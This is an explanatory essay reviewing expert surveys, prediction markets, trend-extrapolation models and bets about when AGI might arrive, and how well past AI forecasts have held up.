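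In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. Seventy-six percent thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would yield AGI. The question didn't include a date, so the result doesn't show that experts think AGI is far off, though people often cite it as evidence of that.

AGI could arrive by 2036 through current methods or, if those fall short, through new ideas. Suppose a researcher gives current methods a 15% chance of producing it by then, and new ideas a 40% chance if current methods fail. The total probability is 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.40, or 49%. This researcher would be among the 76% who consider current methods unlikely to produce AGI, but would still consider AGI by 2036 about as likely as not.

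Doubt about the method is somewhat relevant to the date, because nobody can predict when a breakthrough will come. But it is unclear what "current approaches" covered in early 2025. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Someone who doubted in 2025 that bigger pretrained models would be enough may have been right and still have underestimated how much developers would improve the models they had.

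### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and others every month, along with superforecasters and members of the public. In April and May 2026 it asked about AGI, with an unusually precise definition. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the conditions:

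- The system is commercially available.
- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in *every* mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The question was whether more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. The median expert gave this an 80% chance. Assuming it happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

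The widely quoted date of 2050 leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Multiplying the 80% chance that it does by the 25% chance that it would then arrive by 2039 gives an overall chance of about 20% by that year. The overall chance doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s. These estimates are approximate because they combine medians of separate answers, but they imply that the typical expert gave AGI less than a one-in-five chance of arriving by 2036.

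A low chance of AGI by 2036, as the Institute defines it, doesn't imply a low chance of broad, capable AI by then. A system that beat nearly all lawyers, programmers and accountants would fail the definition if it were a mediocre therapist. On a separate question, the experts gave an average 35% chance that AI's effect on society by 2040 would be comparable to that of agriculture, or even to the rise of humans. They evidently think AI could change the world enormously without meeting the Institute's definition.

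Forecasts of what a panel will agree on are also easy to misread. *Introducing LEAP* originally reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI would write Pulitzer-worthy novels and outcompete any software engineer. The experts had actually forecast what share of panelists would eventually choose that scenario, out of three, as the best description of events. A forecast of 23% could mean a 23% chance that everyone chooses it, or near-certainty that about a quarter of them will. The Institute corrected the wording after a reader objected.

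### Metaculus and "weakly general" AI

Metaculus is a website where anyone can submit forecasts, which it combines into a community prediction. It has two long-running questions about general AI, and both require a single system to meet every condition.

| | "Weakly general" AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a text-only Turing test of the kind set for the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, against judges trying to expose it |
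| Knowledge and language | Score 90% at working out what pronouns refer to in tricky sentences | Average 90% on exam questions in 57 subjects, with at least 75% in each |
| Problem solving | Beat 75% of students on the SAT mathematics exam, with fewer than ten such exams in its training data | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first try |
| Other | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play | Assemble a complicated model car from written instructions, using a robot |
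| Median, late July 2026 | September 3, 2027 | November 8, 2030 |

The "weakly general" question was still open in late July 2026, when Metaculus showed these medians. Although the AI of 2026 is much more capable than these conditions suggest, somebody still has to show that one system meets all of them, and some are hard to test. The Loebner contest no longer runs, and a developer that trains on much of the internet can't easily show that its data contained fewer than ten SAT exams.

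The median forecast for Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) has moved erratically. It was February 2027 in June 2025, June 2028 a year later, and September 2027 within weeks after that. AI didn't get worse between the summers of 2025 and 2026, so the forecasters were probably revising, at least in part, their views about the question's conditions and how someone would judge them.

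The other question includes a robot, which makes it harder than most definitions of AGI, but it is easier in other respects because it does not require a system to do a professional's job or to keep learning after its release. Its median of 2030 is therefore not directly comparable with the expert panel's 2050.

### How the AI Futures Project turns trends into dates

The AI Futures Project is a nonprofit known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Its forecasting model starts with a milestone called the Automated Coder, the point when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

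The model tracks "effective compute", which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. To estimate how much of it an Automated Coder needs, the forecasters extrapolate one of three measures: METR's time horizons, AI companies' revenue, or "coding uplift", meaning how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. Each forecaster picks values for the model's parameters, weights the three measures, and then adjusts the result for anything the model leaves out.

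They trust uplift most, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives a simplified version that anyone can check. It assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially:

Months remaining = T × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Here *u* is the uplift today, *U* is the uplift at which an Automated Coder exists, and *T* is the doubling time in months. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, estimated *u* = 2, *U* = 20 and *T* = 5. Those values imply 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, which points to spring 2028.

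Nobody knows today's uplift very well. Kokotajlo considered evidence ranging from 1.04, the low end of a METR study that METR thinks is biased downward, to 4, the average in a survey of Anthropic's staff.

| Uplift today | Months to an Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| 1.04 | 44 |
| 2 | 21 |
| 4 | 13 |

Even so, the range is only about two and a half years, narrower than in the surveys. The time-horizon version is much more sensitive. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that one of the full model's 33 parameters, which controls whether growth in time horizons speeds up, can move the date from 2028 to 2049. The simpler alternative has eight parameters.

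Kokotajlo was struck that all three measures gave him nearly the same date, but this offers limited reassurance because he chose the parameters for all three. His colleagues were more cautious. Brendan Halstead's version of the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, but he lowered this to 60% because the model seemed overconfident.

The forecasts have changed a lot. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The latest revision, on November 10, concerns a later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expect this milestone in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows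 development. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

The forecasters made the change because METR estimated that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that perhaps 80% of the speed-up is due to AI. However, METR wouldn't be surprised if the speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The forecasters also published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

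None of this directly forecasts AGI, because AI research is one profession and much of it involves code and experiments that a computer can score. The project has a separate milestone for AI that is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. To reach that milestone, automated researchers would have to solve the problems that human researchers haven't, including how to make AI retain what it learns and do work that is hard to check.

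### The fall in pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published previously secret figures on how well its models predict unseen text after pretraining (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as uncertain about the next token as it would be about a coin toss.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed 13 models, all tested on code from OpenAI's own codebase. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. The annual improvement in perplexity rose from about 2% to about 14%, whereas scaling laws would suggest a slowdown.

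One explanation for the sharp fall in loss is that AI has started to speed up the research. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) offers a more mundane explanation, that the fall is partly a backlog. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president described the model released around March 2026 as two years of research arriving at once. If the total improvement is spread evenly over 2022 to 2026, loss fell by roughly 0.05 a year, about twice the earlier rate instead of seven times.

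The measurements may also be flawed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the test text was a small sample and that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can affect the scores. He doubts that this explains the shape of the curve, and such a large drop does seem unlikely to be only a measurement artefact.

Whatever its cause, a sevenfold acceleration in loss does not mean progress towards AGI accelerated sevenfold. Loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while models became far more capable. Kaplan (2026), who published Anthropic's own loss curve on December 4, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss leaves out reinforcement learning.

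Loss has now broken from its trend while broader indices of capability have not, the reverse of the earlier mismatch. METR's researchers proposed a hypothesis to explain this on December 5, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). They suggest that models differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens, so a model can be better at predicting each token without being equally better at reasoning through a problem.

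### A bet and a case against AGI by 2032

Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage's *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets out a bet on whether AI will be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI, bet that it will, and Marcus bet that it won't. A panel of judges will decide. If AI succeeds, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice, and if it fails, Brundage gives $20,000 to one of Marcus's choice. Brundage therefore needs to be at least about 91% sure of winning for the bet to make sense as a gamble, though he also meant it as a public test of his views.

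Some of the tasks look achievable now, or nearly so, such as turning written proofs into a form a computer can check, or learning an unfamiliar video game within hours. Others include following the plot of a new film and writing a legal brief without inventing cases. The hardest three are producing a Pulitzer-calibre book, an Oscar-calibre screenplay and a Nobel-calibre discovery, all with little or no human help. Brundage can miss only two tasks and still win, so AI must complete at least one of these three.

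The bet is still running. In January 2025, only 54 forecasters had contributed to Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. They gave Marcus an 83% chance, before nearly all of the progress described here. AI proofs of famous open problems have since given Brundage a plausible claim to the discovery task. He could win without any single system doing all the required tasks, because the terms refer to AI *systems*.

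Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders made a more detailed sceptical case in 2023, arguing that transformative AGI was less than 1% likely by 2043, which would make it even less likely by 2032. They listed ten things that would have to happen and estimated the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

| Requirement by 2043 | Chance |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent algorithms for AGI | 60% |
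| They find a way for it to learn faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 per human-equivalent hour | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Caution about AI itself doesn't delay it | 90% |
| Wars don't derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
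| Economic depressions don't derail it | 95% |

Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.4%. Much of the pessimism comes from the definition, which covers physical labour and requires AI to be cheap and plentiful. A system that only has to match people at cognitive tasks would not need the robots or most of the chip factories. The probability of meeting the first two requirements is 24%, and adding the cost requirement lowers it to about 4%.

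Long chains like this also tend to produce low numbers, because it is hard to estimate each step as if the earlier ones had already succeeded. If AGI that learned faster than people already existed, investors would spend extraordinary sums on chips and power, so 46% may be too low for that step. If each of the ten steps had an 80% chance, the combined probability would be 11% instead of 0.4%.

The second step of the argument has held up best. Developers still don't have a dependable way for a model to learn on the job as quickly as a person, and a forecaster who thinks AGI requires this can reasonably doubt that it will exist by 2032. But a probability under 1% requires near-certainty that nobody will solve the problem in six years, while AI does a growing share of the research.

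### How past forecasts turned out

Nobody can score the AGI dates yet, but many shorter-range forecasts have come due.

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2016: AI writes a good high-school essay by 2026 | Chatbots were doing so by 2023 |
| Expert panel, 2025: 60% chance that AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 | It solved one in September 2026 |
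| Expert panel: the best model scores 33% on a hard programming test by the end of 2030 | GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed |
| Expert panel, spring 2026: AI reaches 3.4-hour software tasks, at 80% reliability, by the end of the year | It reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed |
| *AI 2027*, published in 2025 | Progress by mid-2026 was about 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario |

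*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) contains the Millennium Prize forecast, and *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* contains the programming forecast. The programming test's questions change over time, so later scores could be lower. Still, the researchers and the panel underestimated the pace of progress every time, whereas *AI 2027* somewhat overestimated it.

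Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Todd says he also underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were the main group to overestimate it, though not by much. What they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months.

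Trend lines also underestimated progress, but by less than the worst expert forecasts. In early 2025 the best model could do software tasks of about an hour, and METR's doubling time was then seven months. Extending that trend gives about eight hours by November 2026, when Kinniment and colleagues measured up to 27 hours. The comparison is rough because the task sets differ, but it puts the trend line about a year behind, while the panel's programming forecast was about five years behind.

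Well-known individuals have more often made predictions that were too early. Of the five prominent predictions resolved by September 2026 in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), four were wrong, including Geoffrey Hinton's that AI would make radiologists obsolete and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The ledger covers "the loudest" predictions, which favours bold ones. Some of these individuals were wrong mainly about the timing. *2025 in AI predictions* includes a 60% forecast that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. That forecast was about nine months too early, whereas the experts still saw a substantial chance that this wouldn't happen by 2040.

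Forecasters haven't always underestimated AI progress. In a survey about 2025, the median forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Participants expected human-level AI by 2030, so they were more bullish than most.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected AGI by 2030 did about as well on the 2025 questions as people who expected it later, so the results don't suggest that forecasters with early AGI dates understand AI better. Two forecasters can agree on next year's benchmark scores but disagree by decades about when such progress will lead to AI that can do most jobs. Moving every AGI date earlier to correct for recent errors would mean assuming that the same bias affects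 forecasts about open-ended work, and very few of those have come due.
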